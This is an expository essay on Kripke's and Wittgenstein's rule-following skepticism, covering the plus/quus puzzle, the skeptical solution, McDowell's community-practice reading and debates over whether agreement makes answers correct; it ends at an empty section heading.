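# Rule-following skepticism and whether different minds can agree on arithmetic and on morals

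## The problem: what makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57

Rule-following skepticism challenges the ordinary assumption that when people have learned a word or a rule, something about them settles how they should apply it to new cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in the middle of the twentieth century, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. It bears on why people who add agree about sums. Perhaps logic requires any mind that adds to arrive at the same totals. Or perhaps people agree because their teachers trained them alike, and a creature with different training or a different nature could reach other totals without making any mistake that it could recognise as one. The problem extends to morals because people also apply words such as "cruel" and "fair" to new cases, and agree about those much less. If agreement about sums rests on shared training, moral agreement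 may rest on something similar but less secure. If it rests on logic instead, the question is whether anything plays the same role in morals.

### The pupil who writes 1004

The Austrian philosopher Wittgenstein tells a story in section 185 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. A teacher has trained a pupil to write out number series on command. At the order "+1" the pupil writes 0, 1, 2, 3, and at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6. He has passed exercises and tests up to 1000. Then the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

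The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he has done, but the pupil doesn't understand. He thought this was what the teacher wanted, and he points at the series and says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he got them all right. Wittgenstein suggests that this person may naturally take "add 2" the way others would take an order to go up in twos as far as 1000, in fours from there to 2000, in sixes from there to 3000, and in bigger steps after that. He compares him to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking along the line from fingertip to wrist.

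The teacher's evidence is the pupil's count from 0 to 1000 in twos, which takes 500 steps. At each step, the pupil's rule and the teacher's rule give the same number. The pupil has a deviant rule, which fits all the cases met so far but differs from the intended rule later.

The teacher will want to say that he *meant* the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. In section 186, Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher also meant that the pupil should write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end. Nobody has infinitely many thoughts of that kind, so the teacher says he meant that the pupil should always write the next number but one, and that all the particular steps follow from that. But the teacher and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence. The pupil may accept "the next number but one" and apply that phrase in a deviant way too.

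Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 comes after 1000. He takes this to mean that the teacher would have said 1002 if asked, much as a person might say that she would have jumped in after a man if he had fallen into the water. He objects to a picture that tends to come with the claim, in which the mind "flew ahead" and took all the steps before anyone wrote them down.

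By section 201 Wittgenstein has turned the difficulty into a paradox. A rule can't settle what anyone should do, since whatever they do will fit the rule on some reading of it. If anything can fit a rule, anything can also conflict with it, so talk of fitting or conflicting no longer means much. Wittgenstein says in the next paragraph that there is a misunderstanding here, but Kripke still treated the paradox as genuine.

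### Plus and quus

Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, restated the paradox in terms of addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Alexander Miller presents it using a man called Jones in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*. Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Everyone has some such limit, because nobody has done infinitely many sums, and Kripke picks a low one to keep the arithmetic easy. Someone now asks Jones for 68 + 57. He works it out and confidently says 125.

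Enter the skeptic, Kripke's imagined opponent, who tells Jones that he should have said 5. The skeptic's ground is that Jones, when he used the plus sign in the past, was using it for a function that Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but points out that if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false.

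Jones's past sums don't supply one. The numbers from 0 to 56 form 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs. Both numbers in each pair are smaller than 57, so the first line of the definition applies and the quus answer is x + y, even when that total is well above 57. The two functions therefore agree on all 3,249 pairs. They disagree on every other pair, because if either number is 57 or more, the sum is at least 57 and quus gives 5.

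| Question | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 + 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 + 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

Jones could have correctly done all 3,249 sums of two numbers below 57, and his record would still fit plus and quus equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* allows the largest number he has added to be 57 itself, which is slightly too high, because someone who had added 1 to 57 and got 58 would already have departed from quus. Having added larger numbers wouldn't help Jones, though. If he has added numbers up to a million, the skeptic can define a function that matches plus up to a million and gives different answers after that.

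Kripke separates two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is metalinguistically correct if the plus sign, as Jones uses it, stands for the function that yields sums. The skeptic questions only the metalinguistic kind. He agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, just as Jones can agree that 68 quus 57 is 5, so Jones cannot answer him by doing the sum again. Different minds might compute different functions when they write "+", or there might be no settled answer about which function a mind is computing, but nothing in the story suggests that the sum of 68 and 57 might vary from one mind to the next.

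Kripke chose numbers only because the rules there are so clear. He also gives an example about furniture, which Claudine Verheggen repeats in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. A "tabair" is a table anywhere except under the Eiffel Tower, where it is a chair. If someone has never seen a table under the tower, their past uses of "table" fit tabairs as well as tables. We could likewise invent a word that matches "cruel" in every case a person has judged so far but differs in some new case. So if the skeptic's argument works, it applies to moral words as well as number words. If moral agreement is more fragile than agreement on sums, quus alone can't be the reason.

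### What an answer has to do

Kripke places two demands on any answer to the skeptic. One, which the Internet Encyclopedia calls the Constitution Demand, is to identify the fact about Jones that made it the case that he meant plus and not quus. This fact must settle the extension of "+" in his use, meaning all the cases to which the sign correctly applies, including those nobody has met. It must make 125, and not 5, the correct answer to 68 + 57. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), most philosophers accept this much. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn, for example, held that a minimal distinction between correct and incorrect use separates words from mere noise.

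Under the Normativity Demand, the fact must also show why Jones is justified in answering 125, so that his answer isn't what Kripke calls an "unjustified leap in the dark". A man might, after a blow to the head, blurt out a number whenever he sees a plus sign, and the number might always happen to be the sum. A doctor who understood the injury could predict that he would say 125, but this wouldn't explain why he *ought* to say it. Kripke describes the relation between what someone means and what he goes on to do as "normative, not descriptive".

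Philosophers disagree about what this second demand requires. Some, such as Daniel Whiting, have argued that it involves real obligations, so that a person who means plus by "+" ought to answer 125. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that uses of a word can be correct or incorrect but deny that meaning is normative in that stronger sense. On Martin Kusch's reading, the state of meaning plus has to guide Jones, and he has to be able to cite it as his reason. Since philosophers agree on the Constitution Demand but not on the Normativity Demand, an answer that fails to single out plus has a much more serious problem than one that singles it out but doesn't explain why Jones ought to answer 125.

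Ted Sider's lecture handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein* gives the skeptical argument two premises. The first is that no facts about a speaker determine that his "+" means addition rather than quaddition (the full name for quus). The second is that if no facts about him determine this, then it is not true that he means addition. It follows that he doesn't mean addition. A straight solution denies the first premise by naming a fact that determines that he means addition. The skeptical solution, which Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, accepts that there is no such fact and explains talk of meaning by a community's practice.

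### Why better memory would not help

Most doubts are about whether we know some fact, and assume that there is a fact to know. A woman may doubt whether she locked the door this morning, but either she did or she didn't, and a camera in the hall would have recorded it. David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction (what entitles anybody to expect that the future will resemble the past?) is similar. Whether the sun will rise tomorrow is uncertain tonight, but by the end of tomorrow it will either have risen or not.

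The skeptic about plus grants that Jones remembers each sum he ever did, that his eyes work, and that he calculates without error. He also grants Jones complete access to his own mind. Any fact is admissible, including facts about Jones's inner life that no observer could check, so the argument doesn't depend on the behaviorist idea that only outward conduct counts. *The meaning paradox* (2020), a university course handout keyed to Kripke's pages, gives the strongest version of this point, that even God, examining a person's mental life, would find no fact that fixed what she meant. The skeptic concludes that if a search under these conditions finds no such fact, none exists.

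Jones's future answers don't settle the question either. Even if he answers 125 for the rest of his life, the skeptic can say that Jones got confused at the first large sum and has stayed confused, and that his old meaning required 5.

Kripke starts from the past, which makes his problem look more like one about memory than it is. He does this because a skeptic who began by denying that words mean anything now could hardly state his own challenge. The skeptic instead grants that Jones's present words mean what they seem to mean, and asks what they meant yesterday. If they meant nothing yesterday, they mean nothing today either, because the same argument will apply to today once it is past.

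The puzzle closest to quus is one about evidence by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, an object is "grue" if it is green before some specified time and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so it is hard to say why this evidence supports predicting that the next ones will be green. Once the time has passed, though, somebody can look at an emerald and find out. No such observation can settle whether a speaker meant plus or quus. Goodman's puzzle can be converted into the skeptic's by asking whether a speaker meant grue when she used the word "green" in the past. If she protests that grue is not really a color, the skeptic asks whether by "color" she meant "schmolor".

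*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds it strange that Kripke calls his skeptical problem the most radical and original that philosophy has seen while also drawing analogies with Hume, Goodman, W. V. Quine and perhaps George Berkeley. This is a fair objection to how Kripke describes the problem, but it doesn't help Jones answer it.

Hannah Ginsborg, whose view Verheggen summarises, reads the skeptic's challenge as one about knowing how to go on. On this reading, the skeptic first attacks Jones's claim to know that 125 is the answer that conforms to his earlier uses of "+". If Jones doesn't know that, he doesn't understand the sign, and so he means nothing by it. Ginsborg replies that a person can know how to go on from earlier uses without knowing what, if anything, they meant by them. Miller, in the same volume, defends the usual reading, on which the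 talk of knowledge is a dramatic device for reaching a conclusion about what facts there are. If Ginsborg is right, a person could answer the skeptic without saying what meaning consists in, and much of the search for a meaning-fact would be unnecessary.

### The quick answers

Most people who first encounter quus have a reply ready. Arguing for the skeptic, Kripke considered at least ten facts that might show someone meant plus rather than quus, and he quickly rejected several.

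We have already seen from the 3,249 pairs that Jones's past use doesn't settle the answer. He can't say that he once told himself to answer 125 to this question, since by hypothesis the question is new to him. He can only say that he intended to do the same thing as before, and the skeptic wants to know what that was.

A much better reply is that nobody learns addition from a list of examples. Jones learned a method: to add x and y, he joins a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles and counts the result. He has this rule in his head, and it gives 125. But the rule contains the word "count", and Jones has counted only so many heaps. Perhaps by "count" he meant "quount". Quounting a heap is the same as counting it, unless the heap came from joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Jones has also quounted everything he has ever counted. He may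 protest that the number of marbles is *independent* of the heap's history, but the skeptic can then ask what he meant by "independent".

School arithmetic doesn't settle the question either, because "carry the one" is another instruction that has been used only finitely many times. The laws of addition don't settle it either. Quus violates the associative law, since (50 quus 50) quus 1 is 100 quus 1, which is 5, whereas 50 quus (50 quus 1) is 50 quus 51, which is 101. So if Jones ever accepted that (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z) for all numbers, it seems he can't have meant quus. But to test the law on these three numbers he would have had to work out 100 + 1, a sum he has never done. Every instance he did test came out the same on both functions. The skeptic will say that by "all numbers" Jones meant all numbers of the sort he was then dealing with.

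Wittgenstein had described this regress in section 198 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where he writes that any interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". A rule for reading a rule is itself a string of words that someone has to apply. This is the strongest part of the skeptic's case, because it doesn't depend on anything odd about the number 57 and applies to any answer that gives Jones another formula.

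A mental image, like a formula, doesn't by itself determine whether Jones means plus or quus. He might picture two heaps of marbles flowing together whenever he sees a plus sign, but he still has to apply the image. A picture of a few marbles is compatible with both plus and quus. Even a picture of 68 marbles meeting 57 would help only if he already took it as an instruction to count and not to quount.

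Kripke argues that a special feeling of meaning plus, recognised from the inside, would not settle the answer either. His example is a headache of a peculiar quality that Jones gets whenever he thinks of the plus sign, which would not help him decide between 125 and 5. Wittgenstein had already questioned the link between feeling and understanding in the pages before the story of the pupil. He imagines a man in whose mind nothing happens except that he suddenly says "Now I know how to go on", perhaps with a feeling of relief, and who then goes on correctly. Wittgenstein thinks that in certain circumstances we would say this man knew. If another man says the same words but then hesitates and gets stuck, we judge both men's words by what they do next, whatever they felt.

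It doesn't help Jones to say that, whatever the sign "+" meant, the thought behind it was about addition. Paul Boghossian, who wrote an influential survey of this debate in 1989, has pointed out that the argument relies only on features of content, so it should work as well against thoughts as against sentences. The thought Jones had when he added 2 and 2 would have to determine the right answer to 68 + 57, just as the sign would.

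The last quick answer appeals to simplicity. Plus takes one line to define and quus takes two, and a sensible person prefers the simpler hypothesis. Kripke replies that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses when there is a fact for them to be right or wrong about, and the skeptic denies that there is one here. The appeal to simplicity also gives an odd account of Jones, who says 125 without first comparing two theories of himself and picking the simpler one. Kripke's reply is good against someone who treats simplicity as *evidence* of what Jones meant, but less good against someone who holds that the simplicity or naturalness of addition is part of what *makes* it what he meant. That proposal, like the appeals to Jones's dispositions or to a machine that computes sums, needs a longer reply than any of the quick answers got.

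### No proof, or no fact

One can draw a modest or a drastic conclusion from the 3,249 pairs. The modest conclusion is underdetermination, which means the evidence leaves open which rule Jones follows, though there may be a fact of the matter. If a burglar leaves a footprint that fits both of two brothers, you can't tell from the print which of them broke in, but one of them did. The drastic conclusion is that there is no fact about which rule Jones follows, which is called indeterminacy. Similarly, if a novelist never mentions how many stairs lead to the attic, there is no fact about how many there are.

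Jones's record and the pupil's 500 correct steps both establish underdetermination. Hardly anyone disputes this, since any finite list of cases fits endlessly many rules, and scientists routinely face the same problem. To get from underdetermination to indeterminacy, the skeptic must also assume that a perfectly placed Jones would find the fact if it existed, and must eliminate every candidate for that fact. Both steps can be challenged. An argument by elimination can fail if its list leaves out a candidate, and a common objection, which Verheggen mentions, is that the skeptic assumes without argument that meaning plus must consist in something else that can be described without using the idea of meaning. The failure of the quick answers is therefore strong evidence that meaning plus isn't a formula, a picture or a feeling, but much weaker evidence that there is no such thing as meaning plus.

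The difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy matters for agreement between minds. Suppose Jones and Smith have given the same answer to every sum either has tried. If their record merely underdetermines their rules, then either they mean the same function or they don't, but neither can prove which. If indeterminacy holds, there is no such fact, and their agreement so far is all the agreement there is. Kripke did not want to stop at the conclusion that nobody means anything. He called it "insane and intolerable" and also self-defeating, which it surely is, since the skeptic needs words to state it.

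### Kripke's argument or Wittgenstein's

Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him", and added that Wittgenstein would probably not have approved of many of his formulations. Commentators therefore call the person who holds the views in the book "Kripke's Wittgenstein" or "Kripkenstein".

Despite Kripke's caution, the first wave of reactions was intensely hostile, according to Verheggen, and almost all the commentators rejected his interpretation. Their main complaint was that Wittgenstein never had a skeptical problem that needed solving. They argued that Wittgenstein set out the paradox in order to dissolve it, by exposing the mistaken assumption behind it, and that Kripke had neglected the sentences in which he does so. A second wave of philosophers then left Wittgenstein in the background and worked on quus for its own sake.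 Many of them were convinced that nobody could simply dismiss the problem, whether or not it was Wittgenstein's.

In the neglected sentences of section 201, straight after the paradox, Wittgenstein writes that the misunderstanding shows in the way we give one interpretation after another, as if each contented us until we thought of yet another behind it. He concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that this grasp shows itself in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. On this reading, the slide from "count" to "quount" to "independent" happens to anyone who assumes that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, so it isn't a discovery about Jones. This reading seems natural, but it leaves Jones with the question of how he can grasp plus without interpreting anything. Wittgenstein's answer begins in section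 202, where he says that obeying a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

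## The view that correct addition depends on a shared practice

Philosophers have based two very different answers to the skeptic on Wittgenstein's remark that obeying a rule is a practice. Kripke's skeptical solution uses the shared practice of adding to explain why people may say that Jones means plus, even though no fact about him settles whether he does. In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), John McDowell argues that Jones really does mean plus, and that the skeptic seems to show otherwise only because he starts from a mistaken idea of what it is to understand a rule. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker reached much the same verdict that year, though they disagree with McDowell about whether a practice needs more than one person.

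### When people may say that Jones means plus

Kripke thinks the skeptic's conclusion is a disaster only for people who hold a theory of meaning he calls classical realism. On that theory, a sentence gets its meaning from its truth conditions, which are what has to be the case for it to be true. Someone who understands "the cat is on the mat" knows that it is true if a certain cat is on a certain mat. Likewise, "Jones means plus" is true only if there is a fact that Jones means plus. If there are no such facts about anyone, no sentence of this kind is ever true.

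Instead of asking what would make the sentence true, Kripke's Wittgenstein asks under what conditions people may appropriately assert it, and what good it does them to have a sentence they assert under those conditions. The conditions for appropriate assertion are the sentence's assertability conditions. These differ from truth conditions in ordinary cases too. A doctor who sees a certain rash and fever may be entitled to say that a child has measles, even if the child turns out to have something else. But the doctor's statement is true only if the child has the measles virus, and on Kripke's account there is no corresponding fact about Jones, beyond his answers, that would make the sentence about him true.

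According to Kripke, people may say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his wrong answers are not often bizarre. If Jones says that 68 + 57 is 115, he has probably followed our procedure but forgotten to carry the one, so we still say that he means addition. If he says 5, no ordinary slip explains it, and after enough such answers we stop saying that he means addition. Kripke doesn't say how many cases are enough, but this vagueness does little harm, since teachers also judge whether a child can add without an exact threshold.

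Kripke also reverses the usual order of explanation. Most people say that Jones and Smith agree that 12 + 7 is 19 because both grasp addition. For Kripke, their agreement about sums like 12 + 7 is our reason for saying that both grasp addition. He treats it as a brute fact about human beings that people with roughly the same training agree.

### Why the grocer has to count as we do

Kripke answers his second question, about the use of such sentences, with an example from the opening of the *Philosophical Investigations*. A customer gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. The customer relies on the grocer to count the way she does, and when she says that he can count, she marks him as someone she can do business with.

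Suppose a grocer adds as if "plus" meant quus. Apples cost one coin each, and a customer orders 68 for one party and 57 for another. The grocer charges her 5 coins in total. Even if she didn't complain, his suppliers would, and nobody could run a shop with him. So people have a reason to keep track of whose inclinations match their own. Kripke thinks that talk of what others mean does this job, and that it does not depend on facts about meaning to do so.

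Kripke models this on Hume's treatment of causes. Hume argued that in a single collision between two billiard balls, we find one movement and then another, but nothing that connects them. We talk of causes only because we have seen many such collisions. In the same way, Kripke thinks we can't find Jones's meaning by looking at Jones alone, and that we can talk of meaning only where we can compare his answers with other people's.

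### Why a person considered alone drops out

Suppose we consider Jones without reference to anybody else. He confidently says that 68 + 57 is 125. Had he felt equally confident in 5, he would have said 5, and by his own standards he would have been just as entitled to. Considering him alone, we can't say that he was inclined to give one answer but should have given the other. Kripke takes this to be why Wittgenstein says in section 202 that nobody can obey a rule "privately". Wittgenstein later imagines a man who keeps a record of a private sensation, and says that whatever seems right to this man is right, which only means that here we can't talk about "right".

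A second person changes this. Smith can judge that Jones was wrong to say 5, because she would give a different answer, and her judgment doesn't depend on how confident Jones feels. Jones can judge her answers in the same way.

Kripke's claim is about a person *considered* in isolation, so it doesn't rule out a Robinson Crusoe who lives alone and adds. On Kripke's view, we can say that Crusoe follows rules, but in saying so we apply our own community's tests to him.

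Blackburn is not convinced that Crusoe needs our tests, because Crusoe can interact with his own past self through the marks and symbols he has left behind. If he adds up two piles of fish on Monday, writes down the total and gets a different one when he recounts on Tuesday, he seems to have discovered a mistake. The reply on Kripke's behalf is that Crusoe has only his present inclination to go on in deciding which count to trust, but the same is true of Jones and Smith when they disagree. Boghossian likewise thinks that one could state assertability conditions for meaning without mentioning other people. A second person makes mistakes easier to catch, because her slips are unlikely to match Crusoe's, but it isn't clear that mistakes would be impossible without her. The dispute over the community view began long before Kripke, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*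 dates it to 1954.

### Following a signpost

The other reading begins a few sections earlier, in section 198, where Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with what he does when he sees it. He suggests that perhaps he has been trained to react to the sign in a certain way and now does so. An objector replies that this explains only how people came to go by signposts, not what it is to go by one. Wittgenstein answers that a person goes by a signpost only insofar as there is a regular use of signposts, a custom.

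In section 199 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein adds that following a rule can't be something that only one man did, and only once in his life, and that obeying rules, giving orders and playing chess are customs. In section 200 he imagines two members of a tribe without any games who sit at a chessboard and go through the moves, with all the right thoughts in their heads. He says we might well say that they were playing chess. He then asks whether we would still have any right to call it a game if they yelled and stamped their feet instead, in a way that suitable rules could translate into a chess game.

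McDowell thinks these remarks show how to avoid the paradox of section 201, whereas Kripke thinks Wittgenstein accepted it. Anyone who assumes that understanding a rule always means interpreting it has two choices. They can accept the regress from "count" to "quount", in which case nothing settles what the rule requires. Or they can say that the regress ends in an interpretation that can't itself be interpreted. Wittgenstein mocks the second idea by comparing it to a super-rigid machine that has already worked out every sum. Kripke assumes that because Wittgenstein attacks this idea, he must side with the skeptic. McDowell replies that Wittgenstein rejects the assumption that leaves only these two choices.

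Without that assumption, a trained walker sees the signpost and turns left, with no act of interpretation in between. Wittgenstein compares this to a drowning man who shouts "Help!" without first working out what the word means. But a moth that flies to a lamp also reacts without interpreting anything, and it isn't following a rule. If trained reactions were just like the moth's, nobody would ever be correct or incorrect. McDowell thinks the walker's reaction is different because it belongs to a custom, in which there is such a thing as going the wrong way. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that using a word without a justification does not mean using it "without right".

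On this reading, there are still facts about meaning. Jones means plus, which commits him to answering 125, and those who share his language can hear what he means in what he says, without inferring it from the noises he makes. The skeptic asked for a description of this fact that doesn't use the idea of meaning, and McDowell thinks the skeptic was wrong to expect one.

Baker and Hacker are harsher about Kripke. They call his skeptic's view "conceptual nihilism" rather than skepticism, because it denies that there is any meaning to know about, and they think it refutes itself. They agree with McDowell that section 201 exposes a misunderstanding, but they deny that a practice needs a community. They think it requires someone to repeat an action regularly over time, which Crusoe can do.

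McDowell warns anyone drawn to the idea that Crusoe could follow a rule alone to check that they are not unknowingly picturing him with a private interpretation in his head. McDowell requires a community mainly because he thinks meaning is possible only where one person can know what another means without interpreting him. Wittgenstein's text doesn't settle whether a community is necessary. In section 199, he denies that a rule could be followed just once, by just one person, but he doesn't say whether one person could follow a rule many times.

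### Agreement and truth

Wittgenstein rejects the idea that an answer such as 125 is right because people agree on it. In section 240 he observes that mathematicians, for example, don't come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule, and that this is part of the framework in which our language works. In section 241 someone asks whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true and false. He answers that what human beings *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. This is agreement "not ... in opinions but in form of life".

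In section 242 he explains the difference with an example about measuring. Communication requires people to agree in their judgments as well as their definitions, which seems to abolish logic but doesn't. Describing a method of measurement is different from obtaining a result, yet what we call "measuring" depends partly on a certain constancy in the results. Suppose ten people got wildly different lengths whenever they measured a table. Asking which of them had measured it properly would be pointless, because they wouldn't have a practice of measuring. But if they normally get about the same result, the table determines whether 180 centimetres is correct. Similarly, if people's answers to sums were this scattered, nobody would be adding. Since they aren't, we can ask what 68 and 57 add up to, and a vote doesn't settle the answer.

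McDowell makes a similar point using another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which someone is told to bring a yellow flower. The person can't justify their choice by saying that the flower gave them a feeling of satisfaction, because the order wasn't for a flower that would do that. McDowell adds that they can't justify it by saying that all the bystanders approved, because the order wasn't for a flower that bystanders would approve of either. Likewise, "68 + 57 is 125" is a different claim from "most people say that 68 + 57 is 125", and only the second could be checked with an opinion poll.

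### When the whole community is wrong, or finite

Communities do make mistakes. In 1873 William Shanks published a hand-calculated value of pi to 707 decimal places. It was wrong from the 528th place onwards, but nobody knew until D. F. Ferguson recalculated the digits in the 1940s. Views that tie correctness to agreement can accommodate this example, since mathematicians eventually agreed that Shanks was wrong. A harder case is one in which every person, and every machine people build, makes the same mistake in adding one pair of twelve-digit numbers and would repeat it however often they checked. If the right answer is just the one the community accepts, then everybody is right about this sum, which seems absurd.

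In a 1980 book, Crispin Wright defended a view of this kind as a reading of Wittgenstein. He held that an individual can be out of step with the community, but that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". Wright (1984) still agreed that the community ultimately does no better than the solitary speaker where objective meaning is concerned, though it makes room for a "thinner" kind of correctness. McDowell thinks this gives up too much. On Wright's view, people make similar noises in response to similar things and feel comfortable doing so, but they have no shared commitments to live up to. It is then hard to see why individuals who fall out of step answer to a standard, rather than merely having the illusion of one.

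Blackburn raises the related objection that a community's record is finite, just like Jones's. Kripke defined a function, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls skaddition, that matches addition for all numbers small enough for us to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 after that. Every sum that people ever do will fit this function. So if Jones's answers can't show that he means plus, a whole community's answers can't show that its members do.

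Kripke anticipated both objections. He denies that the right answer is whatever everyone would give, because that would be a theory of what makes an answer right, or of what fact makes it true that people mean plus. He regards it as a communal version of the theory that a person's dispositions fix what he means, and thinks it fails for some of the same reasons. His own proposal only describes when people assert things. This is a fair reply, but it means that if everybody makes the slip with the twelve-digit numbers, Kripke can't say what makes them wrong, because on his view no fact makes their "+" stand for the function they failed to compute. McDowell can say that their training committed them to carrying the one and that they didn't do it.

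### Whether the skeptical solution undermines itself

Boghossian objects that nobody can deny all facts about meaning and still explain why talk of meaning is worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this objection to two ways of carrying out Kripke's plan.

One option is to say that sentences like "Jones means addition" are all false but useful to assert when Jones's answers agree with ours. J. L. Mackie defended moral talk in this way, as false but good for cooperation. Mackie, however, could appeal to facts about which norms people were complying with. Someone who says the same about meaning is telling us to comply with a norm, namely to assert the sentence when the answers agree, while denying that anyone ever complies with a norm. The skeptic can also question what we mean by "agree". Perhaps the community has always meant "quagree", which matches "agree" in every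 case so far but differs in some new ones.

The other way is to say that sentences like "Jones means addition" don't try to state facts at all. "Let's write a fugue!", for example, expresses a plan and isn't true or false. But even this sentence has a correct use, because a composer called Glenn should say it only if he plans to write a fugue. The skeptic will suggest a different condition, on which he should say it if he plans a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. Everything Glenn has done so far fits both conditions. If no fact rules out the second, the sentence has no definite function. So a philosopher who treats "Jones means addition" this way needs a fact about what such sentences are for, which is one of the facts he was trying to do without.

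McDowell puts the worry more simply. Someone who says that no fact could make it the case that Jones means plus seems to have given up the right to say that Jones means plus, and bringing in membership of a community doesn't obviously restore that right. Harry Stein (1997), in *The Fiber and The Fabric*, argues that the skeptical solution also fails by Kripke's own standards. Kripke thinks that the paradox is absurd unless it comes with a solution, so if the solution fails, we should reject one of the demands that led to the paradox.

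In reply, Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein the view that to call a statement true, or a fact, is only to make the statement. On that view, if we may say that Jones means plus, we may also call it a fact that he does, and Kripke denies only some more ambitious sort of fact. George Wilson developed this idea into a full defense of the skeptical solution.

Wilson distinguishes two skeptical conclusions. The *basic* conclusion is that there are no facts of the kind the skeptic was looking for. The *radical* conclusion is that nobody means anything. The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only if we also accept classical realism, which Wilson takes to be the view that a speaker or community must first single out a property or function and then make it the standard for a word. The skeptic shows that nobody can do this, because they would have to pick out addition in advance and without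 any language. Wilson therefore rejects classical realism but keeps facts about meaning. He suggests that what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time".

This answers Boghossian's objection, because Wilson doesn't deny that there are facts about meaning and so can use them in his account of when to assert things. But if our later use settles what we mean, it is hard to see how our later use could be wrong, and Michael Kremer has accused Wilson of sliding into subjectivism for roughly this reason. Miller thinks Wilson's facts fail the original skeptical challenge. Any stretch of time contains a finite number of uses, so the use of a word up to next year, or up to the end of the species, fits skaddition as well as it fits addition. Wilson's version of the skeptical solution is consistent, but it still has no good answer to Blackburn.

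### Whether McDowell explains anything

The most common complaint about McDowell is that he stops explaining where an explanation is needed, which many readers take as a refusal to answer the skeptic. He says that Jones means plus because his teachers trained him in the custom of adding. The skeptic will ask what makes it a custom of adding and not of quadding. McDowell answers that adding is what these people do when they use "+", and that any deeper description of what they do would leave out that it can be right or wrong.

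McDowell argues in his defense that the demand for a deeper account causes the trouble. Barry Stroud, who agrees with him, calls it an "unsatisfiable demand", because it is a demand for facts that we could recognise before we had any language, and for rules that would tell us what to say about them. This is a good reply to someone who insists on an account that never mentions meaning, but a weaker one to someone who only asks how there can be standards for using words and doesn't mind if the answer mentions meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Verheggen thinks that a philosopher can refuse to reduce meaning to anything else and still say something informative. She suggests that nobody could have the idea of being mistaken without having talked to at least one other person about the world they share. On this view Jones needs someone to talk to, but the two of them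 needn't mean the same things by their words.

Boghossian asks how a custom could *guide* Jones. If following a rule means inferring from it what to do in a given case, then Jones must also follow a rule of inference, and he needs a further inference to apply that one. Miller answers on McDowell's behalf that no such inference is needed, because Jones's training lets him apply the rule directly, and that philosophy can't explain the notion of training any further. This answer stops the regress, but only by taking for granted a kind of training that many philosophers wanted to understand.

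Marie McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, suspects that McDowell has brought back the super-rigid machine. McDowell holds that once Jones understands a series, it is completely settled which numbers he ought to write, and that for someone with the right training, the signpost *itself* shows which way to go. McGinn compares this with Wittgenstein's example of a person who pictures a cube on hearing the word "cube". Wittgenstein says that the picture suggested a certain use, but the person could have used it differently. People believe the picture forces a use on them, he says, only because no other use occurred to them. Any clash is between what this person does and how people in general use the picture.

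McDowell can say that his rules, unlike the machine, guide only people with the right training. This explains who can follow a rule, but not how their training applies to sums that nobody has done. He never claimed to answer that question, and he is no better off on it than Kripke. But his version does let us say that a whole community has made a mistake.

### What agreement does

Wright took from Wittgenstein the view that agreement constitutes correctness, at least in a thin sense. This view has two serious problems. It rules out a mistake that everybody makes and nobody will catch, and Wittgenstein seems to reject it in section 241 of the *Philosophical Investigations*.

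For Kripke, agreement justifies people in saying that someone means addition, but it doesn't make 125 the sum of 68 and 57. Suppose we met beings who all wrote 5 after "68 + 57", agreed with one another about it and used that answer in their shops. Neither side would be justified in saying that the other meant the same thing by "+". Kripke thinks there is no further fact about what either side means.

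McDowell and Stein think agreement makes rule-following possible. Stein holds that acting in accordance with a rule can't be reduced to agreement in what people do, but that facts about meaning are social facts because they belong to practices that people share over time. On this view, the beings who write 5 would mean something definite and could be right or wrong by the standards of their practice. We might come to understand what they mean if we learned that practice. Baker and Hacker agree that practice makes rule-following possible, but they think one person can have a practice.

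Wittgenstein's measuring example supports the idea that having rules requires agreement much better than it supports the idea that agreement makes answers correct. It gives less support to the idea that the agreement has to be between different people. A carpenter who lived alone and got a new length every time she measured the same plank wouldn't be measuring. But if she regularly got about the same length, she would have the constancy that section 242 requires, even with nobody else to agree with.

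## The view that facts about one mind settle what it means by "plus"

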